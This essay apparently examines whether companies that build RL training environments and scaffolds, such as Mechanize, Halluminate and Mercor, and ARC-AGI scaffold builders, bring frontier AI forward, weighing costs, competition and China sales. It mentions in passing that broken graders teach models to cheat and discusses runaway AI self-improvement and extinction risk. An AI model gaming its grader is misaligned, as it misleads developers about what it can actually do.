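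Because bad tasks waste compute, a lab can afford to pay far more for good ones. Suppose it buys cheap tasks at $200 each, and half of them turn out to be useless because the grader is broken. If the lab discovers this only after training, and spends *c* on compute for each task, then each useful task has cost it

(200 + *c*) / 0.5 dollars.

Mechanize estimates that a lab spends $2,400 on compute per task. If a supplier charges $200 per task and only half its tasks work, the lab spends $5,200 for each useful one. A supplier whose tasks all worked could charge $2,800, fourteen times as much, and the lab would be no worse off.

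However, the result depends heavily on the compute figure. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that RL on a hard coding task costs $10 to $1,000, because a lab might do 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to a dollar each. The table shows the most a lab could pay for a task that always works before the cheap tasks become a better deal.

| Compute per task | Cost of each useful task, if half the cheap ones fail | Highest price worth paying for a task that always works |
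|---|---|---|
| $100 | $600 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $2,400 | $1,400 |
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $2,800 |

If Greenblatt's lower figures are right, saving compute doesn't justify paying $2,000 for a task. Mechanize has an interest in the higher figure, and its website has an essay called *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. But labs have increased the compute they spend on RL, so his estimate is more likely to be too low now than when he made it.

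The calculation also leaves out some benefits of a good task. Greenblatt points out that a lab can use the same environment in several training runs before it becomes obsolete. A sound grader also avoids teaching the model to cheat. Besides saving compute, labs buy tasks to compete for customers who write software, and a slightly better coding model could earn far more than the tasks cost.

This may explain why labs have considered spending so much. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year. That is large next to Greenblatt's guess that the company spent around $6 billion in total in 2025, although Anthropic was growing fast. He thought an AI company could reasonably put 5% of its spending into environments. For OpenAI, which he guessed would spend about $30 billion in 2025, that would be $1.5 billion. The report about Anthropic covered only a discussion,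 not what the company went on to spend.

### Whether better environments are "priced in"

Even if environments are this valuable, a company that makes good ones might not speed up AI noticeably. Greenblatt's post contains an argument for this, though he was answering a different question. In 2025, some people thought that labs had so far trained on very poor environments and that AI would leap forward once they got good ones. Greenblatt replied that improvements to environments were "already priced into the existing trend".

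He reasons that AI has improved at a fairly steady rate, and that this trend is the sum of many separate advances. Each seems hugely important to the people working on it, but together they only keep the trend going. He thinks better environments already caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements to them should continue the trend rather than push progress above it.

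Greenblatt argues that even if labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, the extra effort would have to come from other work that was probably not much less productive. Labs are always moving people and money around like this, so the trend already reflects it. He thinks a breakthrough can break the trend, but he counts perhaps two in the last twenty years or so: deep learning at a substantial scale and, less certainly, the scaling up of pretraining.

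He also gives a figure that helps to translate better training into time. Making training four times as efficient, he estimates, amounts to only about half a year of progress. If smaller gains follow the same pattern, making training *m* times as efficient brings progress forward by

6 × log(*m*) / log(4) months.

A supplier whose tasks made all of a lab's training 10% more efficient would then bring the lab's next model forward by about 12 days. That would be a remarkable achievement for one supplier, because RL is only part of training and each supplier provides only some of the tasks.

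Acceleration in the sense used here depends on how much slower progress would be without the product, whereas Greenblatt's argument is about whether progress will exceed the trend. The trend already includes the effect of expected improvements in environments, so progress would fall below it if they didn't arrive. Greenblatt himself says that without such advances "progress would have slowed". He expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, and he thinks labs would be justified in spending a lot on them.

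Suppose, for illustration, that ten equally important kinds of advance produce a year's progress, and that better environments are one of them. If the labs lost that one and did nothing about it, the same progress would take 13.3 months, a delay of about 40 days. But they would presumably move the people and money to other work. If that work were 80% as productive as the work it replaced, the delay would be about a week.

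So Greenblatt's point about labs shifting their effort is a better excuse for a supplier than his claim that expectations already account for its work. But how good an excuse it is depends on how good the labs' next-best option is, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

### Whether the technology would come anyway

Mechanize's founders make a more sweeping defence in their essay *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices people make now. Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, quotes the essay at length and replies to it in *Technocalvinism*. He wants talented people to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

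The founders argue that once the conditions for an invention are in place, somebody soon makes it. They point to inventions that several societies made independently. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately from theirs for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, standing armies and the number zero. The founders see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

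The founders accept that societies sometimes hold a technology back, but think this happens only when there is a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders think AI that can do a whole job is more like nuclear weapons, because AI that only assists workers eventually won't be able to compete with it.

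Drago answers that societies with the means to use an invention often don't. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though handcarts would have been useful. The Romans made excellent concrete, but the method was then lost for almost two thousand years. The founders could reply that everyone got wheels and concrete eventually. Drago responds that if the theory allows unlimited time, no evidence could count against it.

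He also gives examples of people changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, which helped make it cheap. He thinks modern AI came early because of choices that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published the design behind today's language models when it might have earned more by keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return.

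Drago's claim that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer is not convincing. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have become much shorter since 2020, but that can also happen because the earlier forecasts were wrong. The cases of renewable energy and OpenAI are stronger, because in both we can see people putting in money that an ordinary investor would have withheld.

Drago also points out that Mechanize is trying to recruit people. If the result were fixed, it wouldn't matter who joined. He argues that AI has a severe shortage of talent, so what the best people choose to work on affects what gets built.

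Even if the founders are right about the order in which inventions arrive, Mechanize could still affect how soon they arrive. The founders more or less grant this when they say that people can still decide "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave that to somebody else. Hastening it is what their critics object to. The founders' own example also leaves room for choice, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years after it became possible, which is long enough to pass a law or finish a good deal of safety research.

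Greenblatt's account of the trend raises another problem for the founders. He says steady progress is possible because the effort going into AI has grown exponentially. People decide whether to supply that effort, so the trend partly results from their decisions.

A company that hastens automation could also affect what kind of AI people end up with. Drago expects a large market for tools that help workers keep up with automation, but only while ordinary people still earn enough to be important customers. If full automation comes first, such tools may never become competitive.

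### Whether sooner is better

Barnett also defends acceleration itself. He argues, among other things, that a runaway software feedback loop is unlikely. In such a loop, AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster without waiting for more chips. Many people who object to acceleration worry about something like this, so their objection is somewhat weaker if it won't happen.

The essay he wrote with Erdil and Besiroglu suggests a reason to doubt such a loop. They believe that the best algorithms come from applying huge amounts of compute rather than from clever design, and that what models needed in 2025 was better data. If so, a million automated researchers could have ideas very quickly but would still have to wait for compute and good training material. The essay also predicts that full automation of software engineering may come surprisingly late, after AI has taken over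 a large share of other office jobs.

One reply is that automated researchers might find ways to learn more from each experiment, and so make more progress with the same amount of compute. How far this can go is an empirical question, and there is still little evidence on feedback loops.

Another reply is that if a lack of realistic environments is one of the things that would slow a feedback loop down, Mechanize is trying to remove that obstacle, and the more it succeeds, the less Barnett can rely on it. Greenblatt thinks that models that build their own training environments could speed up progress in much the same way as automated AI research. He expected the effect to grow gradually, and guessed in 2025 that models were about three years from building high-quality environments mostly by themselves.

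Critics can also argue that fast progress, even without a runaway loop, could leave too little time to notice dangers and respond. This was one of the worries at the 2025 Georgetown workshop.

Barnett also argues that faster AI benefits people alive now. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI leads to much better medicine and much greater wealth, many people who could have lived to benefit will die during any delay. The launch statement similarly appeals to abundance and higher standards of living, though it doesn't mention deaths.

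The usual answer is that people alive now also have the most to lose if AI goes wrong. The disagreement then depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk, which a rough calculation can illustrate. About 0.7% of people die each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to Barnett, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7% of the people now alive. But if safety work during that year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, the delay would still save more of them than it killed.

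Someone who puts the total risk at 1% and doubts that another year would reduce it much should therefore want AI sooner. Someone who puts it at 10% and thinks a year of work would remove a tenth of that should want the delay, even if the two agree completely about how much the lives of people now alive matter. The same reasoning applies to a delay of a week, as long as the benefits and the risk reduction shrink in proportion. So Mechanize's small size affects how much is at stake in its decisions, but not whether speeding up AI is good.

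Most people live on wages, which full automation would end. The abundance that the founders expect would reach these people only if they owned part of the automated economy or if governments redistributed the income. A critic might add that anyone who wants better medicine could build medical AI without advancing frontier AI. The founders don't think this would be enough, judging by another essay on their website, *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*.

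### Who else would have made the tasks

Whichever side is right about acceleration, Mechanize's contribution to it depends on what the labs would have done without the company. They could have made more tasks themselves, as they increasingly do. Barber and Denain cite job adverts from Anthropic and xAI for people to build environments. A lab that builds its own tasks avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. For tasks about AI research, it also has better experts than any supplier.

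Labs could also have bought from Mechanize's rivals, which have raised a lot of money from investors. Deeptune had raised $43 million by March (Fortune, 2026), and the data company Mercor bought it in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million that same month (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

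A larger rival, Fleet, was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. The research firm Sacra puts Fleet's annualised revenue at $60 million, four times its revenue in the latest quarter.

Each of these funding rounds is larger than the $9.1 million Mechanize announced in April, so if Mechanize had never existed, a lack of money would probably not have stopped someone else from trying the same thing. But many of these companies mainly simulate office work, such as accounting or customer support. They may not be able to make software tasks as good as Mechanize's, at least not quickly, because quality is hard to maintain.

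The Google deal is the best evidence that Mechanize was hard to replace. Google could have bought tasks from any of these companies or hired other engineers, but it discussed paying more than $1.5 billion, three times Mechanize's valuation in April and over $40 million per employee. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's coding agents are generally considered worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google seems to have thought it could not catch up as quickly without Mechanize's employees.

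The figure comes from the talks, not from a published contract, and The Next Web notes that it covers the whole arrangement, including licence fees and salaries. Google has also paid large sums for other teams, including a reported $2.4 billion to hire the founders of the coding startup Windsurf and license their product. A company of Google's size might pay this much to save a few months, even if it could eventually have built the same thing itself. The price is therefore better evidence of how much Google values time than of how long a replacement would have taken to build.

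The deal also won't necessarily advance the frontier. Google was behind in coding, so the new staff may only help it catch up. According to IT之家, they work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which labs often train models on successful attempts from environments. The licence under discussion was non-exclusive, so Mechanize could continue to sell to other labs, but with fewer of the people who made its tasks good, which might slow those labs down slightly.

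No lab has published how much Mechanize's tasks improved the lab's own models, so any estimate of Mechanize's effect depends on assumptions. In the earlier illustration, environments account for a tenth of AI progress, and losing them would delay progress by about 40 days a year. If Mechanize made a twentieth of the useful environments and nobody would have replaced it, it would advance frontier AI by about two days for each year of progress. If rivals and the labs would have supplied 80% of the same benefit, the gain would be about ten hours. The effect would be larger if other suppliers copied Mechanize's way of building graders, because Mechanize would then also have improved tasks it didn't make.

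## Training environments beyond coding and beyond the leading labs

Mechanize teaches models to program, which is a large part of AI research, and it sells to the labs with the best models. Many other suppliers teach models subjects with no obvious connection to AI research, or sell to developers who are months behind those labs. Either kind of supplier could still affect frontier research, but less directly.

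### Finance tasks for the leading labs

Halluminate, a nine-person San Francisco startup, builds training environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers and that annualised revenue has passed the mid-eight figures (Shao 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). If he is right, that suggests revenue of around $50 million a year, or more than $5 million per employee.

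In August 2026 Halluminate published a test in which seven frontier models carried out due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Deal professionals wrote the 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity transactions. In one, the model had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms changed along the way, so it had to find the latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. The best model averaged 51%. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis, or relied on information that later messages had replaced. Halluminate looks for failures like these and builds environments that train models to avoid them.

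Such training could help AI research directly if the skills transfer. Research projects also involve long records and plans that change after each experiment, so a model that learns to follow a deal through 160 files might become a better research assistant. The experiments on small models give this some support, since the models learned more from tasks in which early choices mattered later than from short, self-contained ones.

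Labs also reuse the training material they buy. OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. SemiAnalysis reports that the company pools data from all its programmes for mid-training, and that this improves performance in all areas. Finance tasks could enter a lab's general training in the same way, even if the lab bought them to improve a single product.

But Halluminate's own test is a reason for doubt. Frontier models are already strong programmers, yet the best of the seven scored only about half marks, so coding skill evidently had not fully carried over to due diligence. There is no obvious reason to expect much more transfer in the other direction. Wu says simulating a banker's work is fundamentally different from simulating a software engineer's. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his customers seem to agree.

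A research assistant could also miss a changed instruction or use outdated information, so practice at avoiding these mistakes in other work might carry over to research, but knowing how to value a company would not help it train a model. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the effect of this practice from the effect of learning the subject matter.

A result from Mercor, one of the largest American sellers of training data, shows that a modest number of tasks can improve a large model. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor used 1,928 specialist-written tasks to train a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The model's score on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, or about 54 more tasks solved. These are Mercor's own figures, and they don't show whether the model got better at AI research.

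A lab that wants a better research assistant can buy training environments that are closer to research work. SemiAnalysis reports that Google DeepMind has been particularly interested in environments about machine learning. According to Dina, Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms with large codebases, logs and support tickets, which are much more like a research engineer's surroundings than deal documents are. Finance tasks therefore probably have a positive but small direct effect on AI research.

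Training environments can also speed up research indirectly, by raising a lab's income. A model that can do due diligence is worth more to banks and consultancies, and the lab can spend the extra income on research. Suppose Halluminate's tasks earned the four labs that buy them a combined extra $500 million a year, ten times what the labs pay for the tasks, and half was left after running costs. Each lab would have about $62 million more to spend, or 0.3% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. Even on the generous assumption that research speeds up in proportion to spending, a lab of OpenAI's size would gain about a day per year.

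Some of that revenue wouldn't be new either, because it would come from banks switching from one lab to another. And if Halluminate didn't exist, labs could hire bankers through Mercor to write similar tasks, though they might not be as good.

Halluminate's effect is likely to be smaller than that of an equally good supplier of coding tasks, but it depends just as much on frontier labs for revenue. Wu wants to work with the leading labs first, where the company can help push capabilities forward, and says that neither other industries nor ordinary business customers are a priority. He estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training the best models, which works out to roughly three to four times as complex every year. Tasks that are too simple for the best models may still suit weaker ones, so a supplier has a reason to look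 for other buyers.

### Exclusive and non-exclusive contracts

Most of the cost of an environment goes into making the first copy. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese article citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If a vendor with similar costs sold a new set of tasks for $1 million, it would pay its experts about $670,000 and keep $330,000. Selling the same set to a second lab at the same price would add almost $1 million in profit, quadrupling the vendor's total profit.

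The newsletter ChinaTalk calls the cost of selling a task to more customers "functionally zero". That is a slight exaggeration, because labs run tasks on different software, and SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular frameworks. But adapting a finished task should cost far less than inventing it and checking its grader. Vendors also have a reason to sell quickly, because a task loses value once models can solve it easily.

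A lab that wants a task set to itself has to compensate the vendor for the sales it gives up. If the vendor expects *n* buyers to pay a price *p* each, and further copies cost nothing, it should refuse any exclusive offer below

*n* × *p*.

Halluminate expects to sell to most of the leading labs. For a vendor like that, the formula gives roughly the multiple of four to five that two founders independently reported to Barber and Denain, so the multiple needn't reflect unusual quality. Still, a lab that agrees to pay $5 million for a $1 million task set must think that keeping it from rivals is worth at least the extra $4 million.

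Exclusivity gets more expensive as the number of buyers grows. If a vendor has five American customers at the usual price and could also sell to six Chinese labs at half that price, it would want at least eight times the usual price to sell exclusively to one buyer.

People who build an environment under an exclusive contract keep what they learned, because the contract covers only the product. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes gives them exclusive contracts and advice on building environments. Some vendors use this experience as a selling point. ChinaTalk found Surge AI, another large data company, advertising "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

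### American data in Chinese labs

In November 2026, ChinaTalk reported that it had found at least nine American companies supplying Chinese labs, and that American companies sell these labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. Forbes had published the same figure in an August investigation. According to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian summary of the investigation, this is how much the six largest Chinese labs spend each year on American data-labelling companies.

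Forbes got the figure secondhand, from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. The evidence about the nine companies varies and doesn't show that all of them sold environments. One of the more specific findings, from data that ChinaTalk reviewed, is that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

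ChinaTalk's figures for individual companies mostly agree with other accounts of the Forbes investigation. ChinaTalk reports that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese business. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes for a figure of at least $50 million. Both put the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, which would be $40 million a year at the $2 billion annual rate Mercor had reached. Mercor's chief executive has since said that Chinese customers bring in less than 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article that draws on Forbes.

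These two companies therefore account for at most about $90 million of the $500 million, unless AfterQuery's Chinese sales are well above $50 million. Either Surge, Turing and the rest sell much more than this, or the $500 million total is too high.

If they stopped selling to Chinese developers, AfterQuery would lose half its revenue, while Mercor would lose very little. Yet Mercor seems to want more of this business. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, it plans to open an office in Asia next year to find more customers, including Chinese developers. The founders of its rivals Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denies having helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

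### What a buyer gains from tasks that others have tested

A lab that buys training environments from an unfamiliar vendor risks wasting compute on broken tasks. ChinaTalk says that Chinese labs reportedly avoid this by buying the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI buy. It cites a study in which rollouts took up more than 70% of RL training time. Rollouts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack, so a wasted rollout is a bigger loss for a Chinese lab.

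Buying tested task sets saves a lab only the rollouts it would have wasted on bad tasks, so the saving is less than the full 70%. Its size depends on how early the lab would have noticed the problem. If half of all untested sets are useless and the lab finds out only after a full training run, buying tested sets halves the compute it uses. If a trial using 5% of a full run's compute is enough to expose a bad set, the lab needs on average two trials and one full run for each useful set, and buying tested sets saves only about 9%.

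One lab's success with a set of training tasks is only partial evidence that the set will help another lab, because a task that suits Claude may be too hard for a weaker model. Tasks that have become too easy for the leading labs' models may suit a trailing lab better, and vendors have little reason not to sell them.

The benefits may still be large. Forbes BiH writes that ready-made data lets Chinese companies skip months of development and testing. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments "played a huge part" in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But neither source gives a measurement, and the developers might have achieved similar improvements in other ways.

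Chinese AI developers could buy training environments and data from non-American suppliers. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese investors are trying to set up local data companies that would charge less than Western ones, and Palazzolo notes that Appen, an Australian data-labelling company, increasingly serves Chinese model builders. But SemiAnalysis thinks that successful local suppliers would drastically speed up the growth of RL in China, which implies that local suppliers could not yet fully replace American ones in early 2026.

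Chinese labs can also distil American models, which means training their own models to imitate a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk says this costs much less than RL but argues that RL matters more for a model's final capability, while acknowledging that recent evidence is mixed. Most of the gains in Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, came from RL, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning. If Chinese labs get most of their improvement from imitation, purchased RL environments contribute less than sales figures suggest.

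Chinese labs are also shorter of computing power than of data. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Forbes that data quality matters most after computing power, and Epoch AI calls compute arguably the most important factor in AI progress. American vendors can help a Chinese lab use its chips more productively, but they can't supply it with more chips.

### Prime Intellect's open library

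Most environment companies keep their products private. Prime Intellect instead runs the Environments Hub, an open library where anyone can publish environments or use other people's. This is the opposite of an exclusive sale, because every developer gets the same tasks.

Will Brown of Prime Intellect told Sequoia Capital that the same environment can be used to test a model, train it with RL, or copy skills from a large model into a small one. Prime Intellect mainly wants startups, smaller labs and big companies outside AI to customise models for their own work. Its business is providing the platform for this, from compute to training software, so it has a financial incentive to attract many customers rather than focus on the few best labs.

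Leading labs can use the library too, and some of its contents are closer to AI research than anything Halluminate sells. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as nanoGPT speedrunning, which means training a small language model as quickly as possible. Free tasks give no lab an advantage over the others, but they could still advance the frontier by making all the labs' models better at research. The leading labs probably gain least from them, because their own researchers can write such tasks, while a startup may have nobody who can.

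### Advancing the frontier and catching up

If a leading lab reaches some level of capability on date *L* and a trailing lab reaches it on date *T*, the frontier reaches it on whichever date comes first:

*F* = min(*L*, *T*).

If a leader reaches a milestone in January and a follower would reach it in September, a vendor that helps the follower get there by May halves the gap from eight months to four. That may be very valuable to the follower, but the frontier still reaches the milestone in January. Halluminate's sales can change *L* directly, while sales to Chinese labs directly change only *T*.

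ChinaTalk warns that environments for coding or biology could help more developers catch up and build models capable of cyberattacks or of designing dangerous organisms. EconoTimes notes that the investigation didn't establish that the reported sales covered these areas.

Sales to followers can also change *L* without any competition between labs. A vendor may spend the profit from these sales on more staff and better graders, which then improve the tasks it sells to leading labs. This could be significant for AfterQuery, which gets half its revenue from Chinese customers, though it depends on how the company spends the money. Leading labs can also learn from followers directly. DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish reports on how they train their models, and a leading lab can adopt anything useful in them for free.

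### Whether competition speeds up the leaders

A leader may work faster if it sees its lead shrinking. Even a weak response could matter because so many vendors help followers catch up. Suppose these vendors together bring trailing labs forward by two months, and the leaders respond by regaining a tenth of their lost lead. The frontier would come forward by about six days. In the earlier illustration, Mechanize would bring it forward by two days for each year of progress if nobody replaced the company. All of these inputs are guesses, but they show why competition shouldn't be ignored even if followers never overtake the leaders.

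However, a lab that already spends all the money it can raise has little left to respond with. It might release a finished model sooner without having developed it any sooner. Close followers can even make an advance less worth paying for. If an improvement costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a month until rivals match it, an eight-month lead yields a $600 million profit, while a four-month lead yields a $200 million loss. But a lab that expects to lose existing customers if it doesn't improve its models may have to pay anyway.

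Some evidence suggests that followers compete with the leaders for customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the American coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Improvements at a Chinese lab therefore reached users who might otherwise have paid for a leading lab's model. The Chinese labs' own sales abroad are small. MiniMax earned about $55 million overseas in 2025, 70% of its $79 million revenue, which is tiny beside the leading labs' budgets. But revenue understates the pressure from open models, because companies can run them without paying the developer.

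ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written after a data breach at Mercor in spring 2026, describes specialised data and a clearly distinguishable frontier as quickly disappearing American assets. Townhall reports that Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an advocacy group that wants limits on data sales to China, also argues that the sales have helped Chinese developers build competitive systems. Both accounts support the view that the US-China gap has narrowed, but neither shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did their research faster as a result.

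Some labs pay several times the normal price for exclusive use of a task set, which shows that they worry about rivals. Exclusivity protects their lead by holding others back, but it doesn't speed up their own next model. A lab that spends $5 million on exclusive use of one task set could have bought five non-exclusive sets for the same money, so competition may slow the leader slightly in this case.

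## Scaffolds on the ARC-AGI puzzles: what software around a model adds

Unlike a training environment, a scaffold is useful without access to a lab's training process, so anyone who can pay to use a model can build one. The sooner the next model can get the same result without a scaffold, the less an outsider's scaffold brings that result forward.

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide unusually good evidence of what scaffolds add, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, publishes scores and costs for plain models and for models inside elaborate scaffolds.

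### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two guesses. The rules require no specialist knowledge, and at least two people from a panel of about 400 solved each puzzle. The puzzles are difficult because several rules often fit the examples, but only some of them work on the new grid.

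In one puzzle, water flows down the grid. A model on its own would read the examples, think, and write out an answer. A run inside a scaffold might go as follows.

The scaffold prompts the model for a plan, and the model proposes to let the water fall until it hits something. The scaffold then prompts the model for a program that does this. It also runs the program, which the model can't do by itself. The program gets two of the three examples right but fails on the third, where the water should have spilled over both ends of a ledge. The scaffold sends this error back to the model, along with notes on what the model has already tried, so it doesn't propose the same rule again. The second program gets all three examples right, and the scaffold applies it to the new grid. The scaffold also repeats the procedure several times from scratch. If these runs produce different answers, it prompts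 the model to choose the two most likely to be correct.

The last step matters because a program can pass the check and still be wrong. In the real water puzzle, one of the new grids has walls that block the flow, but none of the examples do.

Many scaffolds are simpler than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, mostly uses two such scaffolds, which it describes in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds a discussion before each action, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

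### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

On 3 February 2026, Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 72.9%. He had no model of his own and paid for access to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. In eight of them a model reads the grids as rows of numbers, in ten it looks at a picture of the grids, and in eleven it writes a program. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

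Different puzzles suit different kinds of attempt. One puzzle seems to require magnifying a small region of the grid. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. Another involves tracing the edges of shapes, and only programs solved it. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to go back to reading the grid cell by cell.

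Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks a first and a second choice. First choices earn two points and second choices earn one, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges found that the attempts disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used one guess for each possibility.

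Most of the improvement probably came from making so many attempts, rather than from the clever judging. Land analysed a run on the public puzzles, which contain 167 grids to solve. At least one attempt was right for 144 of them. The judges picked a correct answer for 127 and pieced together one more from attempts that were all wrong, for a total of 128. By Land's figures, submitting the two most common answers for each grid would have solved 120, or about 72%. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% on the hidden puzzles that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. The comparison is rough because the puzzles differ and Land had tuned his system on the public ones.

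Land also found that some standard techniques made the results worse. He tried asking for hints first, dividing the work into stages, and telling the models in detail how to reason. In each case the answers became less varied, which made it less likely that any of them was right. The final prompt does little more than state the problem and ask for an explanation. These findings come from his experience building the system, not from controlled experiments. A full run cost about $2,400, so he couldn't afford many.

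On the hidden puzzles, Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 alone, but it cost about 20 times as much, at $38.99 per puzzle compared with $1.90. Part of the expense came from failed requests to the models, and the public run cost half as much per puzzle.

### How long the lead lasted

On 12 February, Google reported a score of 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Land's result had come out nine days earlier, but he had submitted his system on 15 December, so a lab's own product took about two months to overtake it.

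Deep Think isn't a cheap, plain model either. According to Land, an earlier preview version cost $77.16 per puzzle, about twice as much as his system, and scored 45.1%. Labs can also raise scores within the products they sell by using more computation on each answer.

An earlier lead shrank in much the same way. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the startup Poetiq had reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. The best plain model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 37.6% at $2.20. By early February, GPT-5.2 alone had reached 52.9% at $1.90, cutting Poetiq's lead over plain models from 16 points to about one in less than three months.

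Scaffold makers can switch to the new model too. Land expects his method to score higher with stronger models, but he expects its advantage over the best single model to shrink. A company in this position could stay a month or two ahead of the labs, but only by rebuilding its product for each new generation of models.

Extra scaffolding doesn't always help, even temporarily. In a 2026 contest on the newer ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, ARC Prize found that one prize-winning entry got its best score with all its extra scaffolding turned off.

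Land tested his method only on grid puzzles, and reaching 73% on them two months early doesn't by itself speed up AI research. Scaffolds that write and test training code matter more for research because they work on research tasks.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with a human.

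ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it compresses the history when the conversation gets too long.

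In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

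Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full comparison shows that memory could make up for a lot of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Both headline scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Even the Standard harness is a scaffold, and it withholds a kind of memory that OpenAI's models normally have in training and in use. It treats every company's model the same way, though, which makes it better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that these features preserve.

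Confusing the two scores exaggerates progress. The news site The Next Web compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in its launch coverage, then corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol got its score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% with the same harness.

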